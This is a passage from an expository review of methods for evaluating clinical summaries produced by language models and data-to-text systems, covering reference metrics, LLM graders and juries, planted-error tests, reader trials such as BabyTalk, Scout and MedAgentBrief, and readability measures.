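Omissions of facts that the notes supported are more informative. Of the 6,301 such facts in the doctors' summaries, Llama left out 4,210 (67%) and Med42 3,601 (57%). The models also included thousands of supported facts that the doctors had not mentioned, some of which may have been useful. An evaluator who compares a model's summary only with the doctor's summary cannot tell whether the model failed to find a fact in the notes or failed to guess the doctor's plan.

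ROUGE and BLEU tracked the part the models could not have found. The next table shows how closely each score tracked the two overlaps across stays.

| Score and model | Correlation with overlap on supported facts | Correlation with overlap on unsupported facts |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, Llama | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| BLEU-4, Llama | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| ROUGE-L, Med42 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| BLEU-4, Med42 | −0.06 | 0.36 |

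A likely reason is that unsupported facts make up four fifths of the doctors' summaries, so they are most of the text available to match. Training a model to raise its ROUGE score might teach it to guess standard discharge advice instead of reading the notes more thoroughly. BERTScore, which compares meanings, showed the same pattern for Llama but no clear pattern for Med42.

The estimate that the notes supported 18.8% of the doctors' facts depends partly on GPT-OSS, the LLM that judged support. It counted a fact as supported only if the notes confirmed every detail, so it would reject a fact over one unconfirmed date. Five clinicians agreed with 19 of the 20 decisions they checked, but that is a small sample. In a larger check, Claude Opus 4.6 judged 797 facts without seeing GPT-OSS's verdicts. It agreed on 88% of them, but found support for 14% of those that GPT-OSS had labelled unsupported.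 If the same rates applied to the doctors' facts, about 28% would be supported, still less than half the share for the models' facts.

The models could take in only about 5,650 tokens of notes (a token is a word or part of a word), so they did not receive the latest notes in 86 of the 200 stays. The missing notes do not explain the result, because the doctors' supported share was even lower, at 14.3%, in the 114 stays with complete notes.

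None of the models were the newest available. Llama 3.3 and Med42 date from 2024, and Gemma 3 and MedGemma, which Dua and colleagues used to repeat the analysis, date from 2025. A stronger model with a context window large enough for the whole record might find more of the supported facts, but it would still lack whatever the doctors knew from outside the notes.

### Language models as graders

An LLM grader takes a prompt containing the source notes, the generated summary and a set of criteria, and returns a score, usually with a short reason. It does not need a reference summary. The graders in this section score a whole summary or check it for particular facts, unlike claim-level checkers such as VeriFact, which give a verdict on each statement.

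Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, tested automatic graders using criteria designed for doctors. The criteria came from *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), which presents the PDSQI-9, a form for rating LLM summaries of patient records. The form covers nine qualities, including whether a summary is accurate, thorough, useful, organised and succinct. Doctors score most of these from 1 to 5 and need about ten minutes per summary.

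The test used 40 summaries of patients' earlier visits, written for a doctor about to see the patient. Croxford and colleagues compared the median scores of seven human evaluators with the median of seven runs of each automatic grader. The best grader was o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. Its intraclass correlation with the humans was 0.818, where 1 is perfect agreement. Each grading took 22 seconds and cost about five cents. On a second set of summaries, which listed patients' current problems, agreement was 0.710.

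These results show that a grader can reproduce doctors' ratings fairly well on average. But the main score combines all the qualities, so it does not show how well the grader identified inaccurate summaries. The choice of grader also mattered a lot. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, reached only 0.332 before extra training and 0.560 after.

GPT-4o, which does not reason first, also gave scores further from the doctors' than o3-mini did on most qualities. The evaluators gave one summary a median of 2 for how well it synthesised the information. GPT-4o gave it 5 and praised it for grouping the medical themes. o3-mini gave it 2 because it grouped separate statements loosely and did not identify the most urgent problem for an emergency doctor. GPT-4o seems to have treated the tidy layout as evidence of synthesis.

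Discussion between graders did not help. Croxford and colleagues had several models debate each score, some told to be strict and others generous, and the best group reached 0.768. In one debate, both graders gave a summary 5 for organisation because it was in chronological order. The human median was 3, and o3-mini working alone also gave 3 because one statement was out of order.

A single grade for overall quality can also hide a trade-off. Dua and colleagues had an LLM compare the Llama and Med42 summaries of each stay. For omitting fewer supported facts, it chose Med42 in 98 stays and Llama in 48. For adding fewer supported facts that the doctor had left out, it chose Llama in 159 stays and Med42 in 21. For overall quality, it chose Med42 in 86 stays and Llama in 77, with 37 ties. Someone who saw only the overall result would conclude that the models were about equal, although they fail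 in different ways.

### Key facts and a jury of models

An evaluator can ask whether a summary contains a particular fact instead of asking for a general score. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach in its MedFactEval method. Senior doctors read the original discharge summaries of 30 patients from Stanford's hospital and chose three facts for each patient that a good summary must include. Of the 90 facts, 46 were about diagnoses and 36 about changes in treatment. One of the few about follow-up was that a patient would return the next week to have a small skin cancer removed.

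A jury of ten different LLMs then decides by majority vote whether the generated summary includes the fact. A similar vote determines whether the summary contradicts the fact.

Seven doctors also judged inclusion for 60 summaries, half written with GPT-4o and half with DeepSeek-R1. The jury agreed with the doctors' majority with a kappa of 0.81 for the GPT-4o summaries and 0.75 for the DeepSeek-R1 summaries. Grolleau and colleagues then compared each doctor with the majority of the other six, and the average kappa was 0.67 for the GPT-4o summaries and about 0.73 for the DeepSeek-R1 summaries. The jury was therefore at least roughly as reliable as one doctor, though its advantage could be due to chance.

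A doctor has already named each fact, so the jury doesn't have to decide open-endedly whether anything is missing, a task at which Fox and colleagues' graders failed. Graders have also done well on other tasks with precise instructions. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a grader sorted AI answers to surgical patients' questions into four fixed categories and agreed with doctors on 93.1% of the answers (kappa 0.852).

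By the jury's count, GPT-4o conveyed 48% of the key facts when it wrote a summary from a single prompt. This rose to 65% with a workflow that drafted the summary from two notes, revised it with each of the others, and then checked it for unsupported claims. Summaries contradicted 10% to 25% of the key facts, depending on the model and workflow. One summary said that a patient had started the blood thinner apixaban, when doctors had switched the patient to it from another drug. Readers of that summary would not have learned about the earlier treatment or wondered why it had ended.

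The scores for included facts have the same possible flaw as ROUGE. The doctors took the key facts from the original discharge summary, but the models received only the earlier notes. If the follow-up appointment for the skin cancer first appeared in the discharge summary, no model could have included it without guessing. Dua and colleagues' results suggest that this could affect many facts, although a major diagnosis is more likely to be in the notes than a follow-up plan. Evaluators could avoid the problem by checking each key fact against the notes before scoring. An LLM also suggested facts that the doctors could choose from, which may have favoured facts that LLMs identify easily.

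Three facts cover only a small part of a hospital stay. If the doctor for the invented patient chose the low potassium, the raised creatinine and the discontinuation of spironolactone, a summary could omit furosemide, or make a false statement about anything outside those three facts, and still get full marks. Grolleau and colleagues therefore recommend using the method alongside broader evaluations.

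### Length and polish

The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports that LLM graders may give fluent text high scores despite factual errors, mistake clear organisation for completeness, and take an assertive tone as a sign of competence. For clinical summaries, it reports that these graders are unreliable at detecting hallucinations and sometimes agree with experts less well than BERTScore does.

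Length is the easiest feature to test separately. *Judging the Judges* (2026) had graders compare answers with versions that contained extra filler, and separately with shortened versions that had lost real content. A grader that judges only quality should prefer the original answer in both comparisons. Three of the five graders preferred the filler, with scores of +0.24 to +0.44 on a scale where 0 means no preference, while Claude slightly preferred the answers without it (−0.12). All four chose the complete answer over the shortened one in 88% to 100% of cases, so even the three that preferred filler could recognise completeness. The test did not use clinical summaries.

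Length is not the whole explanation. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that LLM reviewers preferred scientific papers written by LLMs to papers written by people, although the LLM papers were shorter. The LLM papers also used more varied vocabulary and more complex words, which may have appealed to the reviewers. But the two groups also differed in content, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of style.

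A grader may also favour text from its own model family. Croxford and colleagues looked for this bias and found no sign of it. GPT-4o scored its own summaries lower than the grader Mixtral did on 55% of the qualities. But as *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* points out, if GPT models consistently fail to recognise a certain kind of error, a GPT grader will miss it in a GPT summary, however strict it is about everything else. A jury of models from different companies reduces this risk, provided they do not all miss the same errors.

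To test this directly, researchers could take a clinical summary with a known error, rewrite it in better and worse prose without changing any facts, and see whether the grader's accuracy score changes. None of these studies did that, so the size of the effect in clinical summaries is unknown.

### Errors planted on purpose

A grader can agree with doctors often simply because most of the text is correct, as in the test of VeriFact. If 5 of 100 summaries contain a dangerous mistake, a grader that passes all 100 agrees with a careful doctor 95% of the time but misses all 5 mistakes. Kappa and the intraclass correlation partly correct for this, but the clearest test is to plant errors and count how many the grader finds.

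Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, planted errors in answers to medical questions to test graders that use a rubric, a list of criteria an answer should meet. Using 490 pairs of correct and false answers, they measured how often the correct one scored higher, where guessing would give 0.5. Graders did better with criteria that named specific medical facts than with general ones such as relevance and completeness, which helped little. On the hardest pairs, graders with a detailed rubric reached 0.79. Removing its fact-checking criteria lowered this to 0.66 and raised the share of tied pairs from 3.6% to 39%.

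They then had a model that had not seen the rubrics insert one error at a time into answers from three medical test sets. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, checked a sample of the altered answers and judged in 80% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The rubric score often stayed the same. In the paper's main illustration, an answer with a dose a hundred times too high scores about the same as the safe original, because no criterion mentions the dose.

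MedFactEval has the same gap, because its three key facts act as a very short, specific rubric. Checking them would catch a wrong potassium value if potassium was one of the three, but not an invented allergy. The result also suggests caution about forms like PDSQI-9, where a grader has to find inaccuracies for itself under a broad heading. Checking each claim against the notes would cover unexpected additions. Farrow and colleagues found that adding a fact-checking step recovered some of the errors the rubrics had missed, and that it also flagged some of the original answers.

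For clinical notes, the best evidence comes from Fox and colleagues, whose graders recognised most added or altered facts but did little better than guessing on omissions. Graders did better at checking the actions of AI agents that look up results and place orders in a simulated record system. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), a majority vote of LLM graders detected 87% of planted faults, a checker with fixed rules detected 71%, and the two together detected 97%. The test set's own grader detected 91%, but it passed all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check.

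An agent's log records each action separately, which probably makes a skipped step easier to find than a fact missing from prose. But when a summary is based on structured data, the checking can be split in a similar way between a fixed rule and an LLM grader. For the invented patient, the rule could detect that the last potassium value is below the normal range and require the summary to mention it. The grader could then decide whether "settled with treatment" meets that requirement.

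## Usefulness: whether readers decide better with text than with data

A summary is useful if readers work better or faster with it than with what they would otherwise use. A doctor can take in the invented patient's table at a glance, so a text about it can't help much. But nobody can read all the data from a neonatal monitor, and a cancer patient's file can run to more than 50 pages.

The nurses' ratings of BT-Nurse's helpfulness were only opinions. To measure usefulness, researchers give readers a task that experts can score, and show them the summary for some cases and the graphs or the full record for others.

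### Choosing actions from graphs and from text

In an experiment published in 2005, several researchers who later worked on BabyTalk compared text with graphs, before they had a program that could write the text. They recruited 40 neonatal intensive care staff, eight each from five groups: junior, intermediate and senior nurses, and junior and senior doctors. Each person saw medical scenarios on a screen, half as trend graphs and half as text, and chose the actions they thought appropriate from a list of 18. Two human experts had written the texts, which each covered about 40 minutes and described the baby's condition without interpreting it.

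Staff chose more of the appropriate actions with text than with graphs, but they were no faster. The five groups did not differ significantly in speed or in their choices. Most participants preferred the graphs, so an evaluator who asked only about preference would have recommended the format that led to worse decisions.

Readers may have done better with the text because prose is easier to act on than curves, or because the experts had already done part of the readers' work by choosing which events to describe. If the second explanation is right, a short table of the same events might have helped just as much. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it compared expert-written prose with graphs of the signals.

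*When a graph is poorer than 100 words* (van der Meulen, Logie and colleagues, 2010) tested whether a program's text would also help by adding BT-45's output as a third format. The experiment ran in 2007 and 2008 with 35 staff and 24 scenarios, each based on about 45 minutes of data from a former patient. The graphs resembled those on the ward, so staff were used to them.

The researchers rotated the formats in a Latin square. Every participant saw each scenario once, with a third of the scenarios in each format, and every scenario appeared in all three formats across participants. Without this rotation, one format might have looked better only because it came with easier scenarios or more capable staff. Participants had three minutes per scenario to choose their actions.

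The score rewarded appropriate choices and penalised inappropriate ones:

score = (appropriate actions chosen ÷ all appropriate actions) − (inappropriate actions chosen ÷ all inappropriate actions)

Suppose a scenario has four appropriate actions and ten inappropriate ones. A nurse who chooses three of the appropriate actions and two of the inappropriate ones scores 3/4 − 2/10 = 0.55. Choosing every action scores 0, as does choosing none, so participants could not improve their scores by choosing as many actions as possible. But the score does not weight actions by importance. Each inappropriate choice here lowers the score by 0.1, whether it is an unnecessary blanket or a dangerous drug.

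| Format | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Graphs | 0.33 |
| Text written by BT-45 | 0.34 |
| Text written by human experts | 0.39 |

The human-written text was significantly better than the graphs, which agrees with the 2005 result. But the difference of 0.06 is modest, equal to about a quarter of one appropriate action per scenario in the example with four appropriate actions.

Decisions made with BT-45's text were not significantly better or worse than those made with the graphs. Van der Meulen and colleagues describe them as "at least as good", which is a stronger claim, because a test can fail to find a difference when it has too few participants. To show that one format is no worse than another, researchers need to decide in advance how large a loss they would accept, then show that the data rule out a larger one.

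The researchers also suggest that computer-generated text could particularly help inexperienced staff. This is plausible because a junior nurse may overlook an event in a graph that a senior nurse would spot at once. But the 35 participants were spread over several grades, so only a few were junior nurses, and one or two unusual people can change the average of such a small group. The 2005 experiment found no significant difference between grades, though that does not rule out junior staff gaining more from text.

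### Where the computer text fell behind

BT-45's results varied widely between scenarios, which its average does not show. Its text did badly compared with the human text when the right response was to attend to the monitoring equipment, manage the baby's temperature, or do nothing.

The first two weaknesses come from the program's design, which left out sensor artefacts and usually separated the core and toe temperatures. The third probably does too. A program that reports the most important events of any 45 minutes will report something even when the baby is well, and a list of events can suggest that someone should act. A human writer can make it clear that the baby is stable.

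These results showed the developers which kinds of decision suffered, something they could not have learned from an accuracy check or the overall mean.

The experiment still leaves out much of what happens on a ward. Participants could not look at the baby, ask a colleague or wait for the next reading, and nobody carried out the actions they chose. The researchers had also checked the texts beforehand, so the experiment did not test how staff would respond to a wrong text, which would require planting errors. A program could score well in this experiment and still do harm on a ward if staff acted on errors in its texts.

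### Finding facts in a long record

Before seeing a new patient, a doctor may have to read years of documents to learn the patient's history. Three experiments tested whether a summary or a search tool makes this faster without adding mistakes.

*Data-to-text summarisation of patient records* tested a rule-based program with 21 clinicians at a teaching hospital, nine of them final-year medical students. They imagined they were about to see two cancer patients for the first time and answered ten questions about each, such as what surgery the patient had had and when the cancer had returned. They used the original hospital documents for one patient and three generated summaries for the other, one of the whole history in chronological order, one organised by medical problem and one by treatment. All the material was on paper, and the researchers varied which patient came with the summaries and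 which format came first.

*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) is the LLM study closest to this one. Eight physicians answered 19 questions about each of eight patients admitted with heart failure. They had the record for every patient, and for some patients they also had an LLM's summary of earlier notes. The LLM extracted facts listed in a heart failure template, such as measurements of how well the heart pumps, and then wrote a summary of them with references to the notes.

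The third experiment, Gao, Balu and colleagues' *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, tested Scout, Duke's search tool, with 20 staff from seven specialties. Each person completed ten cases of a realistic task, such as preparing a cancer patient's details for a meeting of specialists. They did five cases with Scout and five with the record alone. The researchers randomized which set came first and asked participants to verify Scout's output. The times for Scout include writing the prompt and waiting for the answer.

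| Study | Minutes with the record alone | Minutes with the summary or tool | Quality of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Data-to-text summarisation of patient records* | 11.90 | 6.07 | 75% of answers correct with the record, 80% with summaries |
| Verma and colleagues | 10.30 | 9.45 | 88.1% correct with the record, 86.7% with the summary added |
| Gao and colleagues | 9.67 | 6.03 | Accuracy 0.20 points higher with Scout, on a scale of 0 to 10 |

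The time savings were statistically significant in the first and third studies but not the second. None of the accuracy differences was significant.

The cancer study gives fairly good evidence that its summaries did not make clinicians much less accurate. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the published figures, runs from about 0.2 fewer correct answers out of ten to about 1.1 more. But the evidence covers only two patients, and the questions were about the kinds of event that the program was built to report.

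The procedure also explains some of the halved time. Clinicians had five minutes to read before the questions, which the reported times do not seem to include. The first patient's summaries of problems and treatments totalled about 600 words, short enough to finish in that time, while the full record had 8,190 words on 54 pages. Clinicians with the summaries may therefore have started the questions knowing much of the material, while the others still had to search through paper. A doctor with a searchable electronic record would probably lose less time.

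The summaries also left out information doctors wanted. One clinician complained that they did not show whether the patient's anaemia was causing symptoms or whether her pain was under control. None of the ten questions covered either point, so these omissions could not lower anyone's score.

### Why two language model studies found different savings

Scout saved more than three minutes per case and the heart failure summaries saved less than one, but the two results are compatible. Verma and colleagues analysed only 59 completed reviews, and times varied widely between physicians. A rough calculation from their averages, treating the reviews as independent, gives a range from nearly three minutes saved to about one minute lost. The physicians also became faster with practice, from 12.5 minutes on their first case to 8.6 on their last, a larger change than the summaries made.

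The tools also helped in different ways. A Scout user could ask for the document the task required, but the heart failure summary was the same for every question, so the physician had to find each answer in it or go back to the record. Physicians used the summary alone for 82.7% of the questions about heart procedures, but for only 27.6% of those about reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors, a common type of heart drug.

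The study found no clear time saving from having the summary. Physicians who relied on it more did finish faster, and Verma and colleagues present this as a sign of its potential. But the physicians chose when to rely on it, and they may have done so for patients whose summaries happened to contain the answers or whose histories were simple. Those reviews would have been quicker anyway. Only the comparison between having and not having the summary avoids this problem.

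The accuracy figures also depend on whether cases are grouped by use of the summary or by its availability. The study's abstract reports 88.0% correct with summaries and 86.4% without, but this compares questions that physicians chose to answer from the summary with questions they answered from the record. When the researchers grouped cases by availability, accuracy was lower with a summary (86.7%) than without one (88.1%). Both differences are small enough to be chance, but only the second comparison bears on whether a hospital should provide the summaries.

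Gao and colleagues assessed quality better than the earlier studies because they decided in advance how much loss they would accept. A senior physician from each specialty scored the finished documents from 0 to 10 without knowing which ones came from Scout users. They would call Scout "non-inferior" only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores lay above −0.5 points.

| Quality | Difference with Scout (points out of 10) | 95% confidence interval |
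|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +0.84 | 0.44 to 1.24 |
| Accuracy | +0.20 | −0.20 to 0.61 |
| Relevance | +0.05 | −0.33 to 0.43 |

All three passed, and completeness clearly improved. The scores apply to documents that a person had checked, not to Scout's unedited output. They also depend on one physician per specialty, who wrote the task and chose the patients. A rare dangerous mistake can also be missed in an average, since one very bad document among 100 would lower the mean by less than a tenth of a point.

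In both studies, users' impressions differed from the measurements. Seven of the eight physicians in the heart failure study said the summaries would save them time. Scout's users reported a lower average workload with the tool than without it (24.1 versus 32.8 on a scale of 0 to 100), but rated their own performance slightly worse. Gao and colleagues suggest that people who search a record themselves become familiar with it and so feel more confident in the result.

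All three experiments tested whether clinicians could find and report information. BT-45's readers had to decide what to do for the baby, which is harder. A doctor could correctly report the invented patient's last potassium value and still fail to order another test.

### A prediction model in place of the reader

Experiments with clinicians are small because clinicians' time is expensive. *DistillNote* (Oss Boll et al., 2025) tested more than 192,000 summaries by using a prediction model in place of human readers. If summaries keep the information that matters for a diagnosis, a model trained on them should predict that diagnosis about as well as one trained on the full notes.

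The researchers took 64,734 hospital admission notes from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, and had LLMs summarise them in three ways. A "one-step" summary came from a single prompt. A "structured" summary joined the answers to four prompts, which covered the main complaint, medical history, examination findings, and social and family background. A "distilled" summary condensed the structured one. The researchers then trained three LLMs to predict from each type of text whether the patient had heart failure.

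They measured the predictions by AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with heart failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Text | Average length in words | Average AUROC over three models |
|---|---|---|
| Full note | 412 | 0.939 |
| One-step summary | 262 | 0.927 |
| Structured summary | 195 | 0.921 |
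| Distilled summary | 87 | 0.900 |

The abstract describes the shortest summaries as about 20 times smaller than the notes, but 87 words is about a fifth of 412.

Oss Boll and colleagues conclude that the summaries kept most of the diagnostic information. On average, the distilled summaries retained 96% of the full notes' AUROC (0.900 ÷ 0.939). That percentage understates the loss, because guessing would score 0.5. The share of patient pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 6.1% to 10.0%, an increase of nearly two thirds. The loss also depended on the model. With distilled summaries, a version of DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.917, while the smaller Phi-4 fell from 0.941 to 0.873.

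An LLM grader gave the distilled summaries the highest scores for factual accuracy, but they were the worst for prediction. A developer who chose by factual accuracy alone would have picked the summaries that lost the most information. Two clinicians preferred the one-step version to the distilled one in nine of 12 comparisons, both for relevance and for supporting decisions.

However, a prediction model is in some respects a poor substitute for a doctor. It learns from thousands of examples which words tend to accompany heart failure, and can use them even in a text that would confuse a person. The notes also included patients' medical histories and current drugs. A mention of earlier heart failure, or of a drug such as furosemide, could reveal much of the answer, so a summary might score well by keeping only a few such words.

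The method also tests one diagnosis at a time. For the invented patient, a summary could keep everything that points to heart failure and omit the low potassium, and its score would not change. Researchers could repeat the test with other outcomes, but each would need its own records and training. DistillNote is therefore best suited to screening many versions of a summariser before clinicians try the best ones.

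### Drafts for the doctor who writes the summary

A discharge summary has two users, the hospital doctor who writes it and the doctor who receives it. Most trials of LLM drafts measure the effect on the writer.

One way to judge a summary's usefulness is to measure how much physicians change it. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians edited summaries of 100 hospital stays to meet a quality standard. They changed an average of 31.5% of each LLM summary and 44.8% of each physician-written summary. The study presents this difference as evidence that the LLM's summaries were better. The difference suggests that they needed less work, but physicians can correct only the faults they notice.

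Stanford went further and tested its drafts on current patients. The workflow, MedAgentBrief, is the one Grolleau and colleagues had tested with key facts from past discharge summaries. For ten weeks in 2025, it used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write drafts every night for the patients of a 24-bed unit and emailed the drafts to the unit's 11 physicians. The physicians could edit or ignore the drafts, and they used the text in 219 of 384 discharges (57%).

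The main outcome was whether an unedited draft could have harmed the patient. Physicians gave feedback on 100 drafts and reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. They saw no potential for harm in 88 drafts, a possibility of mild harm in 11, and likely moderate harm in one. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* reports possible mild harm in 21 drafts, but the ratings would then total 110 for 100 drafts.

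According to Stanford, the draft with the most serious rating said that the patient had stopped intravenous antibiotics and switched to tablets. It omitted that the patient had already finished a nine-day course and that the tablets were to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. A reader could easily have concluded that the original infection still needed treatment. Independent reviewers later judged that the draft posed no risk.

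These ratings are encouraging, but they probably overstate the drafts' safety. Physicians gave feedback on 88 of the 219 drafts they used and only 12 of the 165 they didn't, so the sample overrepresents drafts that were good enough to use. The physicians also knew the patients, which helped them notice errors but may have made omissions seem less serious than they would to a reader who had only the text. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* quotes the study's list of common omissions, which includes diagnostic uncertainty and competing explanations. If a summary leaves out that uncertainty, a general practitioner has little reason to reconsider the diagnosis.

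The physicians saved much less time than they believed. They thought they had saved more than ten minutes per summary, and according to TechTarget, nearly a third estimated more than 15. The record system's logs showed a saving of at most 2.9 minutes, from 10.7 to 7.8, which was not statistically significant. Of the seven physicians with earlier data, five became faster and two became slower.

Stanford's researchers think checking a draft felt like less effort than writing from scratch. The physicians may also have counted time spent reading the patient's notes, which a log of time spent in the discharge summary would not include. One physician said the drafts helped most with complicated patients whom she met shortly before discharge. One draft drew attention to anaemia, which had not been central to the stay but which the patient's regular doctors needed to know about. Neither the logs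 nor the harm ratings would record this improvement in the summary's quality.

Average burnout fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale of 0 to 4, a statistically significant change. But only ten physicians completed both surveys, and two of them reported more burnout in the second. Mental workload, measured separately, did not change significantly. The pilot had no control group, so a quieter season, a change in staffing, or the physicians' knowledge that the tool was meant to help them could also have lowered the burnout scores.

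A randomised trial can deal with that problem. UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool* describes one that randomly assigns 284 outpatient physicians to use Epic's summariser or work as usual for 90 days. According to its title, the aim is to reduce clinicians' "cognitive task load", the mental effort of their work. Even a clear reduction would not show whether physicians make better decisions with the summaries, which is what the neonatal experiments tested.

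## Fit to the reader, and power to change what the reader does

The readers in those experiments were clinicians, who know the vocabulary and can go back to the record when a summary is unclear. Most patients and parents cannot, and a text for them may also be meant to comfort or persuade.

A text fits its reader if the reader can understand it, it covers what they need to know, and its tone suits the situation. The reader may still not believe it, or may believe it and do nothing. Suppose the invented patient receives this sentence: "Your potassium was low when you left hospital, so your doctor should check it again." The patient might understand every word but take it for a warning that everyone gets, or might believe it and never book the blood test. Ratings and readability scores can measure fit, but researchers can measure a change in behaviour only by finding out what people did.

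### One baby, two reports

BT-Family, the BabyTalk program for parents, was built on BT-Nurse and used the same records. *Generating Affective Natural Language for Parents of Neonatal Infants* (Mahamood and Reiter, 2011) includes reports from both programs about a seven-week-old boy born at 24 weeks. The nurses' report covers a 12-hour shift, and the parents' report 24 hours, including that shift.

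| Subject | Nurses' report | Parents' report |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1113 g | Up from 860 g to 1113 g since last week |
| Breathing | Type of support, pressure, oxygen level and blood gas results | A machine helps him "breathe more comfortably", and his oxygen is down from 56% to 21%, the same as normal air |
| Current problems | Five, including bacterial sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection | None listed |
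| Overall condition | Some drops in heart rate and oxygen saturation | "Stable during the day and night" |

The parents' report also names the nurses who looked after the boy and mentions his visitors. Mahamood and Reiter added such details because parents had shown interest in them, although clinicians did not consider them medically relevant. BT-Nurse selected events by medical importance, while BT-Family covered fixed topics, mainly weight, breathing support, feeding and tubes.

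BT-Family also softened its text by explaining treatments in terms of their benefits, adding reassuring sentences, and describing trends only if parents would see them as good or stable. When oxygen needs fell or weight rose, the report described the change as a positive development. If the baby had lost weight, the report would give the new weight without mentioning the loss, then add that staff would continue to provide "all the support he needs".

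A check for omissions would count the missing weight loss as a fault, although the omission is deliberate. Under the same rule, a summary for the invented patient would give the potassium of 3.2 without the previous day's 4.4.

### Testing the softer version

Mahamood and Reiter first planned to use the softer style only for parents under stress. They estimated stress from 13 items in the baby's record, most of them about the baby's health, and compared the estimates with questionnaires from eight mothers. The correlation was −0.50, so mothers with higher estimates tended to report less stress. With only eight mothers, this could easily be chance, but it did not support the estimates.

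They then showed two versions of part of a report, one softened and one plain, to 13 parents who had previously had a baby in neonatal care. The parents saw both versions for each of ten imagined babies, five with high stress estimates and five with low ones. They did not know which version was which or why the two differed.

Parents chose the softened version 80% of the time in high-stress cases and 87% in low-stress cases, although the researchers had expected them to prefer the plain version when the baby was doing well. The team dropped both the stress estimates and the plain version.

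These results cannot show that parents preferred the tone. In the low-stress cases, the softened text also contained more information, because the plain text left out the trends. In the high-stress cases, some parents found the plain text too technical. Softened texts rated higher for emotional tone were also rated higher for understandability (a correlation of 0.89), but nobody tested what the parents understood. One parent found some of the softened language "a bit patronising".

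The parents were also not choosing whether to be told about a bad trend in their own child. Most were well educated and well off, their babies had already left neonatal care, and they did not know that the program withheld bad trends. Their preference does not show that parents would accept that rule if someone explained it. Mahamood and Reiter planned two more studies with parents on the ward, one of which would count how often parents opened the reports.

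### Parents' and cardiologists' ratings

In a later study, *Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Clinical Summaries Through a Dual-Perspective Framework* (Han, 2026), cardiologists and parents rated the same LLM summaries of notes on 50 children in a cardiac intensive care unit at Stanford. GPT-4o mini read the assessment and plan from two consecutive days and explained the changes in six to eight sentences. Two cardiologists from a group of eight and two parents from a group of ten rated each summary, with the original note beside it. The parents all had children with heart conditions, but the notes were about other people's children.

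| Quality rated, from 1 to 4 | Parents | Cardiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 3.25 to 3.36 on three questions | 2.97 on one question |
| Readability | 3.36 | Not asked |
| Accuracy | Not asked | 3.19 |
| Completeness | Not asked | 3.04 |

Parents gave statistically significantly higher helpfulness ratings than cardiologists did. The published test result implies that a randomly chosen parent's rating would be higher than a randomly chosen cardiologist's about 61% of the time, counting ties as half. But the test treated 200 ratings from 18 people as independent, which makes the difference look more certain than it is. The two groups also answered different questions. Parents rated how helpful the summaries would be to them, while cardiologists had to guess how helpful they would be to a family.

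Han concludes that evaluations without parents may underestimate how valuable such summaries are to families. That is possible, because parents can judge better than doctors whether an explanation helps them. But none of these parents had a medical background, so they may have missed errors or gaps that lowered the cardiologists' ratings. Parents found some summaries very helpful that cardiologists found unhelpful. Checking those summaries against the notes could show whether the doctors had undervalued them or the parents had missed problems.

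The paper also says that physicians judged accuracy less favourably than parents did, but parents never rated accuracy. Their scores for readability and helpfulness do not measure it.

### Simple words and careful statements

Han's prompt asked for text that a reader in the sixth to eighth year of school could follow. By the Flesch-Kincaid formula, the summaries came out at 10.6, although the parents found them easy to read. The formula estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

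grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The sentence about the invented patient's potassium has 15 words and 22 syllables, so its grade is 7.6. The false sentence "Your potassium was fine when you left hospital, so your doctor need not check it again" also scores 7.6. The formula does not measure truth, and it measures difficulty only roughly. Ayadi and colleagues point out that the medical term "ptosis" (a drooping eyelid) can score as easier than "congratulations" because it has fewer syllables.

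The same team found that its instructions to stick to the record and preserve uncertainty reduced unsupported claims in the menstrual health summaries but also raised the reading grade.

| Flesch-Kincaid grade | Plain prompt | Constrained | Constrained with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.4 | 9.9 | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6 | 9.7 | 10.4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 10.6 | 12.2 | 12.3 |

GPT-4o's summaries also grew from an average of 4.8 sentences to 8.7 across the three conditions. The number of medical terms per summary roughly doubled, so readers had more terms to get through, although the number per 100 words fell slightly. Retrieval supplied plain definitions for some of these terms, but the formula does not account for helpful definitions.

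Accuracy itself may not have made the text harder to read. The plain prompt was for a friendly summary in "simple language". The constrained prompt also specified lay language, but it gave the model the role of a "highly precise" clinical assistant and set out headings for the answer. Any of these differences could have raised the reading grade. A fairer test would keep the strict rules and add a target reading level, though Han's result suggests a model may miss the target.

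Tone changed as well. Ayadi and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku score each summary from 0 (reassuring) to 1 (alarming). GPT-4o's average rose from 0.17 to 0.23 with the strict instructions and fell to 0.18 with retrieval. The scores don't measure whether the tone suited the facts, so a low score is not necessarily good. A false reassurance such as "potassium settled with treatment" would probably score low.

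### The STOP trial

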